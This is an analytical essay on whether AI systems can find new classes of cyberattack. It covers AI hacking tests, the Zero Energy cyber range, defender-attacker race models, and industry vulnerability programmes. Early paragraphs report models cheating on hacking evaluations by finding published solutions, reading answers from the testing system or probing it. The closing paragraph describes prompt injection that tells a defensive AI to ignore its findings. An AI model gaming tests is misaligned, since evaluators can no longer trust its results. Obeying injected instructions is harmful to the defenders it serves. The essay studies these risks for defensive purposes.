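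Later tests found the same problem in many models. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 hacking exercises under three sets of instructions and checked all 1,518 transcripts. With the ordinary instructions, 37.1% of the passes involved cheating, such as finding a published solution or reading the answer from the testing system's files. The strictest instructions cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, and shifted the remaining cheating from web searches towards probing the testing system.

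Changing the environment can work better than giving instructions. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) reports that simple changes to the environment removed 87.7% of exploits, cutting the exploit rate from about 6.5% to 0.8%, without making models worse at the tasks. In *Maco-RL* (2026), models in training copied finished solutions from a project's saved history and from leftover copies of its code, so the researchers deleted both.

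By December 2026, cheating rates varied widely between models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in tests by the AI safety company Gray Swan, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%. These rates depend on a model's inclination to cheat as well as its ability, so a low rate isn't evidence that a model couldn't find flaws to exploit.

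Most of these flaws would be familiar to a security engineer. Leaving the answers where the model can read them, or letting the model's program alter the scoring program, is an ordinary access-control mistake. These cases are good evidence that models use access that test designers forgot to block, but poor evidence that models can discover new classes of attack. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's isolated red-team AI agents built a hidden CPU cache channel* describes isolated agents communicating through a shared cache, which is closer to the processor attacks. However, researchers had asked the agents to look for hidden channels, and this kind was already known.

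### How well the analogy holds

The older cases strongly support one part of the unknown-channels argument, that a searcher can use a channel without understanding it. Thompson couldn't explain exactly how the unconnected cells worked, and the program had been given no information that such an effect was possible. It needed only a way to try circuits and measure the results.

With 250,000 tests, the search could try almost none of the about 10⁵⁴² possible strings of 1,800 bits. It succeeded only because a slightly better circuit got a slightly better score. Thompson had earlier recorded only whether the output was above or below the voltage that separates a 0 from a 1, and those experiments failed. Someone attacking a real system often gets only a refusal or a crash, which doesn't show whether the attempt was close. The password check in the first section was easy to break because its timing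 gave the attacker that feedback, one character at a time.

The searchers could also fail without consequence. The Q*bert program could lose hundreds of thousands of games, whereas an attacker who fails that often against a guarded network is likely to be noticed. Except in hide-and-seek, nobody was defending the system during the search. Any behaviour that raised the score was good enough, but an attacker usually has to break one particular rule.

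Language models need far fewer attempts on each task because they can read the code and reason about it, but they have usually already had a great many trials during training. Thaman compared two related models and found exploits in 0.6% of runs for one and 13.9% for the other, which had received much more reinforcement learning. METR likewise thinks o3 learned to cheat because cheating earned higher rewards in training.

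### Attackers who can copy their target

Some of these differences shrink if the attacker has a copy of the target. Anyone can install the same browser or operating system as the victim and attack it in private. Failed attempts then use up only computing time, and trials can be extremely fast. Baker and colleagues' agents played 132.3 million games in 34 hours, or about 1,080 a second, a rate that would attract attention on almost any live system.

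A copy also gives the attacker better feedback. The attacker can stop the program at any point, read its memory, and see how far an attempt got before it failed, which is more like Thompson's score than a yes-or-no answer. METR found that o3 cheated much more often when it could see the scoring program, which is consistent with this, although task difficulty may explain part of the difference.

Copies of hardware are less exact. When Layzell replaced the transistors in one of the evolved oscillators with nominally identical ones, its frequency changed by as much as 30%. An attack that relies on such details might work on the attacker's chip and fail on the victim's, which is a problem for Rowhammer but mostly not for Spectre.

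Thompson proposed testing every circuit on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures, so that only circuits that worked on all of them would score well. Thompson thought this would probably work. An attacker could do the same with ten copies of a target, or could adapt the attack to the victim's own chip. Adapting Thompson's circuit to another chip took 100 generations, or about seven hours of tests, but an attacker would need access to the target, which a defender would try to deny.

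A simulation contains only the behaviour that somebody put into it. Layzell simulated the evolved oscillators, including all the stray capacitance expected in the real circuit, and the simulated versions didn't oscillate. Bird and Layzell argue that a search inside a simulation therefore can't discover a new physical channel. They did get one circuit to work in simulation by adding the oscilloscope it used as a path to ground, but by then they knew that the oscilloscope mattered. An attacker's simulation would have the same gaps as the defender's threat model if both relied on the same description of the machine.

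This limit applies to physics much more than to software. An emulator that runs a program's actual code reproduces the program's bugs, including ones nobody knows about. A search in an emulator could find a flaw like the one in Q*bert, but it could find a leak like the coupling between cells in Thompson's circuit only if the emulator's author had included it.

Even with a perfect copy to practise on, an attacker still has to make the attack work on the real target. The copy holds different keys and passwords, so the attack has to extract the real ones from the live system, whose settings may also differ. If the attack works as often as the Q*bert trick, 8 times in 30, a single attempt has a 27% chance of success. Three independent attempts have a 61% chance of at least one success, but the defender may respond after the first. The attacker can make the attack more reliable by practising on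 the copy, but can't learn from it what the people guarding the real system will do when something looks wrong.

The hiders in hide-and-seek could respond to the seekers' box riding only through further training. A human defender can disconnect a machine within minutes of an alarm, or change it before an attack so that the attacker's copy is out of date. An attacker may have no copy of a custom-built controller in a guarded building, and would then have to steal the design or do all the searching for flaws on the live machine.

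## New attack classes compared with known ones used at scale

An attacker who can practise on a copy of the victim's software may never need a new class of attack, because most software still has flaws of familiar kinds. An AI system that found and exploited those flaws easily could do enormous damage.

### What attackers use

Google's Project Zero team tracks zero-days that attackers have used in the wild. Stone (2021), in *A Year in Review of 0-days Exploited In-The-Wild in 2020*, reports that six of the 24 detected in 2020, a quarter, were closely related to vulnerabilities that were already public. The patches for another three were so poor that attackers could get around them with small changes (Dark Reading, 2021). In the first half of 2022, at least nine of the 18 zero-days were variants of flaws that had already been patched (Stone, 2022). The Record's *More than 40% of zero-days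 in 2022 were variants of previous vulnerabilities* counts 41 zero-days for the whole year.

Google counts a zero-day as a "variant" only if it is closely related to one particular earlier flaw, so a buffer overflow in code that nobody had attacked before would not count. The 2022 zero-days that were not variants therefore did not necessarily belong to new classes. Memory corruption, one of the oldest kinds of flaw, was behind the vast majority of zero-days in 2020. Stone told a conference in 2021, "We are not requiring attackers to come up with all new bug classes".

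From 2023 to 2025 the yearly total was about twice the 2022 total, but it didn't rise steadily. Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026), in *Look What You Made Us Patch*, count 100 in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025. All these figures include only attacks that somebody noticed, and an attack that silently reads memory is easier to miss than one that takes over a machine.

There is almost no public evidence of real attacks using Spectre or Rowhammer. In 2022 the engineer on LessWrong said that nobody had reported a Rowhammer attack on a real target, and Cloudflare saw no sign that anyone had exploited its Spectre weakness in the three years before researchers did. In 2021 the security researcher Julien Voisin found working Spectre exploits on VirusTotal, a website that scans uploaded files for malware, but they seem to have come from a commercial tool that companies use to test their own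 defences.

SQL injection and return-oriented programming were once new classes of attack, and attackers now use both routinely. Whether attackers adopt a new class depends mostly on how much effort it takes. Spectre and Rowhammer take a lot of effort and usually require the attacker to run code on the victim's machine, and someone who can do that can often find an ordinary flaw that gives them full control. Attackers have ignored Spectre because they have easier options, and they might start using it if those options disappeared.

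The number of ordinary flaws recorded about doubled in 2026, passing 100,000 by mid-November, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). The security firm VulnCheck credits AI with most of the increase, and says the share that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%. At that rate, the number of exploited flaws also roughly doubled, from fewer than 700 in 2025 to about 1,400 in 2026. (Each flaw counts once however many victims it has, so the number of attacks could have changed by a different amount.) Google's 90 zero-days are a small fraction of the exploited flaws in the 2025 figure. The two counts come from different organisations, but the gap suggests that most exploited flaws were already public when attackers began to use them.

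### Attacks with AI in 2026

In the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real computer systems during security tests. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that most of them got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed login details. Software makers had been issuing patches at record rates, but as of 22 September nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks.

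Two months later Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the attackers use *agentic frameworks*, programs that let a language model operate hacking tools by itself. Security testers wrote these programs to find weaknesses in their clients' systems. One such program, Artex, was reportedly used in an attack on the European Commission in October.

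The NCSC found nothing "new or novel" among the weaknesses these attackers exploit, and said the frameworks give a typical attacker no capability they didn't already have. But the frameworks are fast, cheap and exhaustive, so they can now find in minutes a forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years. The NCSC believes standard good practice would prevent nearly everything it has seen. In its annual review, *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), it likewise expects AI to make attackers faster and more efficient without fundamentally changing their goals.

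This is good evidence about criminals who use cheap models, but weaker evidence about the most capable attackers, because the frameworks are easy to detect. A government that had used a strong model to find a new class of attack would have good reason to use it quietly, and the NCSC might not detect it.

### What AI systems have found

When Anthropic announced its Mythos Preview model in April 2026, it said the model had found thousands of zero-days, including some that people had missed for decades, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*. The ones described in detail, such as the flaw in the FFmpeg video library, belong to known classes. Anthropic later reported exploits for Windows that cost about $2,000 each. At that price, how many exploits an attacker can have depends more on money than on rare expertise.

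Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a public benchmark, and found exploitable zero-days in browsers and operating systems without human help. A perfect score means the benchmark can no longer measure improvement.

Irregular, a company that tests the hacking abilities of AI models, has published more detail about what Astra found. In its FrontierCyber tests, a model receives a goal and a piece of real software or hardware in which nobody has planted a flaw. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and describes three of its zero-days:

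- A memory error in a widely used database system let an attacker on the network run commands on the server.
- A memory error in a browser's JavaScript engine let an attacker run code inside the browser process. Irregular had switched off the browser's sandbox, the barrier that separates web pages from the rest of the computer, so a complete attack would need another flaw to escape it.
- On an up-to-date phone, an app with permission to read text messages could also change or delete them.

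The third is a case of missing authorisation, and all three are new flaws in known classes.

Irregular sorted the challenges by predicted difficulty. Astra solved 63% of the Easy ones, 30% of the Medium and 39% of the Hard, so the predictions weren't very accurate. It solved none of the Elite ones, and Irregular says its abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets." The Elite result is limited evidence of this, because if the percentages are shares of challenges solved, at most about 26 of the 226 challenges were Elite. A model that solves one in ten such challenges on average would still fail all 26 about 6% of the time, and more often if there were fewer.

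| Model | What it found | Kind of discovery |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | Out-of-bounds write in FFmpeg | New flaw, known class |
| Mythos Preview, with human experts | Two flaws in the macOS kernel | New flaws, known classes |
| Mythos Preview | Better attacks on HAWK and seven-round AES | New attacks on particular algorithms |
| GPT-6 Astra | Memory errors in a database and a browser | New flaws, known class |
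| GPT-6 Astra | Unauthorised changes to text messages | New flaw, known class |
| GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra | A way through the Zero Energy test network | New attack path |

### The Zero Energy test

A *cyber range* is a simulated network on which people or AI systems can practise attacks. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a range called The Last Ones. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had built it to resemble a small, weakly defended company and had deliberately left a route through it.

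AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a much harder range with no such route. Zero Energy simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months on it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC helped review the design. The network has three separately administered parts, for corporate work, management and research (Zorz, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, 2026). Internal traffic is signed or encrypted, administrators have a dedicated workstation for sensitive tasks, and software on each machine looks for malicious activity.

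Each model started with access to a computer on this network but no username or password. Its goal was to obtain the password hash of the main administrator account in the research section. On Windows networks, an attacker can often log in with the hash instead of the password.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
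| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI's chief executive had expected the range to remain unsolved for much longer, according to Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*.

The test had several limits, most of which made the attack easier. AISI switched off the models' safeguards against misuse. No security team was watching the network, and AISI had disabled a Windows feature that protects stored login secrets because it didn't work well in the simulation. The machines also lacked the latest patches. The most serious problem was a mistake in the router's settings, which let the models disguise their connections as coming from inside the network. This let them reach protected services without first breaking into any of the machines meant to block access.

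The lack of internet access and human help could also have worked against the models, as could the network's small size and lack of real users to deceive. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling". It also notes that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time or different instructions. Twelve successes on one network are strong evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra can reliably break into that network, but only one data point about networks in general.

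AISI says the models carried out "original and experimental security research". They formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. The work drew on cryptography, network protocols and operating system internals. AISI had not seen models behave this way in its earlier ranges.

Original research can produce a single new flaw, a variant or a new class of attack, so the way the models worked doesn't establish which kind they found. The stated aim of *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) was to see whether models could find an attack *path*, meaning a series of steps through one particular network. The one step that Zorz describes in detail, forging where a connection comes from, is a technique from the 1980s applied to a configuration mistake. Zorz also says that the models devised new techniques, and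 some of these may well be new variants. But neither AISI nor Zorz describes a new mechanism that would work on many unrelated systems, so the attack is best classified as a new path, probably made of known techniques and variants of them.

AISI thinks the results support OpenAI's decision to rate both Astra models "Critical" for hacking, the highest level in its safety framework. OpenAI says a model can reach this level by devising and carrying out "novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when given only a general goal. A novel strategy doesn't have to involve a new class of attack.

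"Hardened" is also a relative term, which helps explain why Irregular and AISI seem to disagree about Astra. Zero Energy consists largely of ordinary commercial software that experts had configured carefully. That software still has millions of lines of code that could contain familiar mistakes. Zero Energy is much better defended than most company networks, but very different from a controller with one narrow input and a small program that has been proved correct.

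### Whether an AI system has found a new class

Under the definition used here, a new class of attack must have a shared mechanism, break an assumption, and work on more than one product. No publicly known discovery by an AI system meets this definition. The memory errors and the missing permission check don't qualify because their mechanisms are old. The HAWK attack uses a new idea but applies to only one algorithm.

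Under a looser definition, where any technique that experts hadn't published counts as a new class, Mythos Preview's fingerprint for AES would qualify, and some of the models' work on Zero Energy might too. But humans find new classes every month by that definition, so it doesn't distinguish surprises like Spectre from routine discoveries.

The lack of a public example is only moderate evidence that current models can't find new classes. Irregular withheld the technical details of Astra's zero-days because some of the flaws may still be present in deployed systems. People can also be slow to recognise a new class, as they were with format strings. And most of these tests reward a model for reaching a goal by any method, so a model that can succeed with an ordinary memory error gains nothing by looking for a less familiar attack. A new class is most likely to show up in tests where no known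 kind of attack works, and few such tests exist.

### Two routes to catastrophe

Known attack classes are dangerous because an attacker can use them against many targets. Using an AI to attack 10,000 ordinary networks at $168 each, the median cost for Zero Energy, would cost $1.68 million. If 5% of the attempts succeeded, the attacker would get into 500 networks at about $3,400 each. Both the cost and the success rate are guesses, because real networks have defenders and the Astra models started from an unusually good position. But the conclusion doesn't depend much on them, since even a 1% success rate would give the attacker 100 networks.

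Whether 500 break-ins amount to a catastrophe depends on what the networks control. NCSC's *Cyber chief* warns that Britain could face AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years, and blames longstanding weaknesses that organisations have not paid to fix. In October, Sabin (2026) reported new research on AI attacks against power and water systems. In November, according to Geller (2026), AI found widespread flaws in internet-connected devices faster and more cheaply than humans could. Neither attacking infrastructure nor finding these flaws requires a new class of attack.

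But an attack on this scale is hard to hide. Once defenders notice the first victims, they can disconnect machines and warn everyone else, and if the attack belongs to a known class, they already know what kind of fix to look for. Models may also be improving more slowly at stealth than at breaking in. In Irregular's evasion tests, Astra succeeded 52% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 51%, although Astra did much better than Sol at most other tasks.

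Attacking at scale helps much less against a well-built system. Suppose an attacker needs to get into one of ten controllers designed to block every known class of attack, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake that lets a known attack through. The chance that at least one is vulnerable is about 0.1%, and repeated attempts don't help if none of them contains such a mistake. A new class of attack could greatly raise the chance of success because it might break an assumption that all ten controllers share.

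Even then, a new class may not be the easiest route, because the attacker might send valid commands from a nearby office network or deceive an engineer. An attacker needs a new class only when the designers have limited what valid commands can do and protected the people and suppliers around the system. Few systems meet that standard today. Those that do could include a vault for the weights of a powerful AI model, or the computer meant to contain such a model while researchers test it.

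Most of the near-term danger from AI hackers therefore doesn't depend on the unknown-channels argument. The argument matters for the small number of systems that people might want to rely on completely. It would matter for more systems if defenders removed most of the known flaws from ordinary software, because attackers would then have a much stronger reason to search for new classes of attack and could use AI systems to do it.

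## Whether defensive AI can find new attack classes first

Defenders can use AI to search for new attack classes too. But if both sides have equally capable models, the defender has to find a class, recognise which systems it affects, design a defence and deploy it on the affected machines. The attacker only has to find the class and one system it works on.

### Who has the advantage at each step

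Defenders have better information than attackers for finding a new class. A chip maker has the circuit designs that Fogh lacked when he looked for Meltdown, and it can test a processor before anyone outside has one. The advantage is smaller for software. Anyone can read open-source code, and the security writer Bruce Schneier predicts on Schneier on Security that AI will soon be able to find flaws in commercial programs from the shipped product alone. Attackers can also search wherever they like and stop at the first success.

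Working out what an attack class affects is easier for attackers, who need only one vulnerable target, than for defenders, who need the full list. But current AI is well suited to this step, because once somebody has described a class, a model can check a huge amount of code for it.

Defenders, unlike attackers, have to repair flaws, and their fixes must stop the attack without breaking anything that legitimate users rely on. Schneier is less confident that AI can patch flaws as easily as it finds them, because patching takes more testing and a broader understanding of the program. Deploying patches is harder still, because large organisations delay updates for fear of breaking their own systems, and some older devices can't receive updates at all.

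### A model of the race

This example leaves out repairs for now and assumes that each side takes two years on average (an invented figure) to find a given class, with the same chance of success every day. If both start together and search independently, the defender finds the class first half the time. But an attacker needs only one way in, so if there are five classes, the defender has to find all of them first. The chance of that is (1/2)⁵, or about 3%.

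With a six-month head start, the defender has a 22% chance of finding a given class before the attacker begins. In the other 78% of cases, either side is equally likely to find it first, so the defender's overall chance of finding it first is 61%. The chance of finding all five classes first is only 8%.

Searching ten times faster than the attacker helps the defender more than a head start does, because the defender then finds a given class first 10 times out of 11. Combining the two is much more effective, since the faster search has a 92% chance of finding the class during the head start.

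| Defender's advantage | Finds one given class first | Finds all five first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 3% |
| Six-month head start | 61% | 8% |
| Ten times the search speed | 91% | 62% |
| Both | 99% | 96% |

Ten times the computing power may not make the search ten times faster, especially if it involves physical experiments. The last result also assumes there are only five attack classes. With 50, the same two advantages give the defender a 69% chance of finding them all first.

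The result changes if both sides' models find attack classes in the same order. If they also work at the same steady pace, a defender with a six-month head start finds all five classes six months before the attacker. With no head start, whichever side is slightly faster finds every class first, so the defender's chance of finding all five first rises from 3% to about 50%.

There is some evidence that different searchers find the same flaws. Two days before Pwn2Own Berlin, a contest in which hackers demonstrate new exploits for prizes, Mozilla patched a Firefox flaw found with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that five of the six Firefox entries then withdrew, which suggests that several contestants were relying on that flaw. A third of the Linux flaws that an OpenAI model found were also already being discussed publicly. But these were individual flaws, not new classes of attack,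 and an attacker who expects defenders to run the same model has a reason to use a different one or prompt it in more unusual ways.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a two-year competition for systems that find and patch flaws without human help. In the 2025 final, seven teams' systems worked for about 143 hours on real open-source programs in which the organisers had planted 63 flaws. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the teams together found 54 of them (86%) and patched 43 (68%). In the semifinal a year earlier, teams found 37% of the planted flaws and patched 25%. Patches in the final took 45 minutes on average, and each task cost about $152.

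The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA initially counted 18, but *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) later reported 25, of which the teams had patched 12.

Some results support the idea that defenders benefit from seeing code early. In many of the tasks, the systems received a recent change to a program, as a developer would see it before release. Of the 22 planted flaws that the teams found but ordinary fuzzing missed, 15 were in these tasks. Defenders would also need to work out what a new class of attack affects, and several systems did something similar on a small scale in another program, where the same mistake occurred in five places inside one large function. They recognised the pattern and fixed all five, including some they hadn't shown how to trigger.

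The patches were less reliable than the headline figures suggest. Zhang and colleagues also tested Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, and a minimal patching agent taken from the winning team's system on the same flaws. Experts reviewed every patch that passed the automatic checks and judged 38% of Claude Code's and 46% of the minimal agent's to be wrong. Some stopped the crash but left the underlying mistake, and one made an image decoder produce the wrong colours at the edges. Two of the more accurate competition systems had error rates of 16% and 21%. These tests used models from 2025, and newer ones are probably better. But if a new class of attack affected 1,000 programs and one patch in five was wrong, 200 programs would stay vulnerable while their owners thought them safe.

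The challenge's results are weak evidence about whether AI can find new classes of attack. Most of the planted flaws were modelled on old ones. A system also had to prove that a flaw existed by supplying an input that made the program crash or behave abnormally, and a program that leaks data through Spectre does neither. The checks could miss even a known kind of flaw. One planted arithmetic error required a different error detector from the usual one. Several teams had included that detector, but only one handled the flaw correctly.

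### Glasswing and Daybreak

AI companies have tried to give defenders a head start. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its Mythos Preview model from the public and gave access to roughly 50 organisations, including Microsoft and Apple, under Project Glasswing. Anthropic also used its models to search open-source software for vulnerabilities and reported them to the people who maintain each program.

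Finding flaws has been much faster than fixing them. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, a report for Infosecurity Magazine, cites VulnCheck's count of 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more reported to maintainers, based on Anthropic's public ledger. On those figures, maintainers had fixed about 4%.

Anthropic (2026) gives a higher figure, with 629 of 5,087 reported flaws (12%) patched by 2 November. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that this includes every flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whereas the 217 are only those marked "fixed" in the ledger. The choice of count affects whether fixing seems to have stalled. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports only 15 new fixes between early September and early November. But Garrity's *The Anthropic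 Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) puts Anthropic's September total at 421, so that total rose by 208 in the same two months.

The backlog of unpatched flaws is still growing. In May, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) listed 1,596 flaws reported and 97 patched. Since then Anthropic has reported about 21 flaws a day, and maintainers have patched about three. At that pace, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear the backlog even if no more reports arrived.

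Much of the delay comes from checking whether the flaws are real. Anthropic's models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws by November, and outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) says the company is "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings." The company has sent some reports to maintainers without outside review, which gives the maintainers more to check. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, looked at 34 of Anthropic's reports and found that 19 weren't vulnerabilities and six were minor, with the other nine still pending.

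Reports that wait too long can also lose their value. By September, maintainers had patched 18 of the flaws before Anthropic told them. By November, about 1,650 entries in the ledger were marked as duplicates, up from two in September. VulnCheck takes this as a sign that other people are finding the same flaws. However, some may be repeats among Anthropic's own findings, and Anthropic updates the ledger in large batches.

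The public totals leave out what Glasswing's partners fixed in their own products. Anthropic reports that one Palo Alto Networks release had more than five times the usual number of patches, and The Next Web that Oracle switched from quarterly to monthly patches. A large company with its own security team can evidently make better use of a head start than a volunteer can. (VulnCheck sells data about vulnerabilities, and Anthropic sells the model, so neither is a neutral judge of the programme.)

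In *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, published on Schneier on Security, Bruce Schneier and David Lie point out that industrial controllers, medical devices and older embedded systems were mostly outside this arrangement. Mythos alone may do worse on such unfamiliar software, but an attacker who knows the field could make up for that. They add that the security company Aisle reproduced many of Anthropic's published examples with smaller public models, so the head start may have been shorter than it seemed.

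OpenAI's Daybreak programme has put more emphasis on repair. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Daybreak to Help Defenders Patch Flaws* reports the company's view that fixing flaws is now harder than finding them. A related project, Patch the Planet, addresses the main problem with Glasswing's reports. Researchers check findings, remove duplicates and verify patches before maintainers have to deal with them, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI wants AI to fix vulnerabilities, not just find them* (2026).

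In August OpenAI gave vetted defenders a model called GPT-5.6-Cyber, which carries out 95% of advanced hacking requests in the company's tests, compared with 1.5% for the standard version. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* notes that this came days after OpenAI delayed Astra, a more capable model, because of Astra's hacking ability. Defenders therefore got a stronger tool while Astra was still unavailable to attackers. OpenAI has also committed $1 billion in subsidised access over six months to groups such as local governments, community banks and open-source maintainers, some of which Glasswing's original partners didn't represent.

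OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) says the new model found over 400 flaws in one operating system's kernel that could give an attacker extra privileges. The only fix the paper describes as complete is for a Chrome flaw in which the compiler wrongly left out a bounds check.

Slow repairs haven't yet led to many known attacks on these flaws. VulnCheck traced the discovery of 442 published vulnerabilities to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited two of them. But both programmes have mainly found flaws in known classes, which are easier to fix than flaws in new ones.

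### Why a new class takes longer to fix

A maintainer can often fix a single flaw by changing a few lines of code, but Spectre and Meltdown required processor makers, operating system developers, browser makers and cloud companies to change their products together in secret. The flaws became public on 3 January 2018, seven months after Horn told the chip makers. This was six days earlier than planned, because outsiders had noticed the unusual changes to Linux and begun to guess the reason. The Graz researchers had found Meltdown partly by following the same clue. An attacker's AI could watch every public project at once for such clues, so deploying a defence can reveal the attack class.

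The first fixes were also unreliable. Later in January, Intel told customers to stop installing its update for Spectre because it made some computers restart unexpectedly.

Hardware takes much longer. Intel's first desktop processors with built-in protection against Meltdown came out in October 2018, 16 months after Horn's report. Large cloud companies keep servers for about six years. If they replace these servers at an even rate, half the old ones will still be running three years after the new chips go on sale, or more than four years after the report.

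Repair time can undo the defender's advantages in the model. Suppose the defender has both the six-month head start and the tenfold search speed, but must also finish the repair before the attacker finds the attack class.

| Time needed for repair | One given class | All five |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 96% |
| Seven months | 87% | 50% |
| Four years | 16% | 0.01% |

If repairs take four years, searching even faster hardly helps. A defender who found every class instantly at the beginning of the head start would finish repairs in time only if the attacker took at least another three and a half years to find the class. The chance of that is 17% for each class.

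The model is too pessimistic in some ways. An attacker needs time to turn a discovery into a working attack, and defenders can often partly fix a flaw in software while they wait for new hardware, as they did with KAISER for Meltdown. Machines also stayed vulnerable to Spectre for years with almost no public evidence of real attacks. But the calculation shows why it is so important for defenders to find a class before a product is released. If Intel had discovered Meltdown while designing the affected processors, it could have changed the design without a secret repair effort or millions of machines to replace.

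### Whether the flaws could run out

Once a defender fixes a flaw, attackers can't use it against any updated copy. Schneier on Security therefore describes an optimistic future in which AI finds and patches flaws as a normal part of writing software. Schneier calls perfectly secure code impossible, but thinks new code could have no easily found flaws and might eventually become "essentially vulnerability-free". He is less hopeful about older software, especially in devices whose makers have no security team.

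One objection is that people keep writing more code. Schneier himself says that programs written by AI are generally full of vulnerabilities. New kinds of software also bring new flaws. Matthews (2026) reports in *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'* that the security firm Alt Security found dozens of flaws in programs built around the Model Context Protocol, a standard, then only two years old, for connecting AI assistants to other systems. Developers had released fixes for five of the flaws, but many of the others still had none.

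Suppose a program gains 100 new flaws a year, while its developers remove half of those present at the start of the year. The number of flaws will settle at 200, whether the program began with 10,000 or none. If the developers instead remove 90% each year, it settles at about 111. If they still remove half but use AI to catch 90% of new flaws before release, only 10 a year get through and the number settles at 20. Checking new code before release therefore does more in this example than searching harder through old code.

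The same calculation can't give the number of attack classes that will remain, because a new class, like prompt injection, may come from a new technology rather than a mistake in one program. Schneier is unsure whether anyone will ever solve prompt injection, and attackers could also use it against a defensive AI. An AI that searches for attacks has to read code, messages and records that an attacker may have written, and any of these could contain instructions telling the AI to ignore what it finds.
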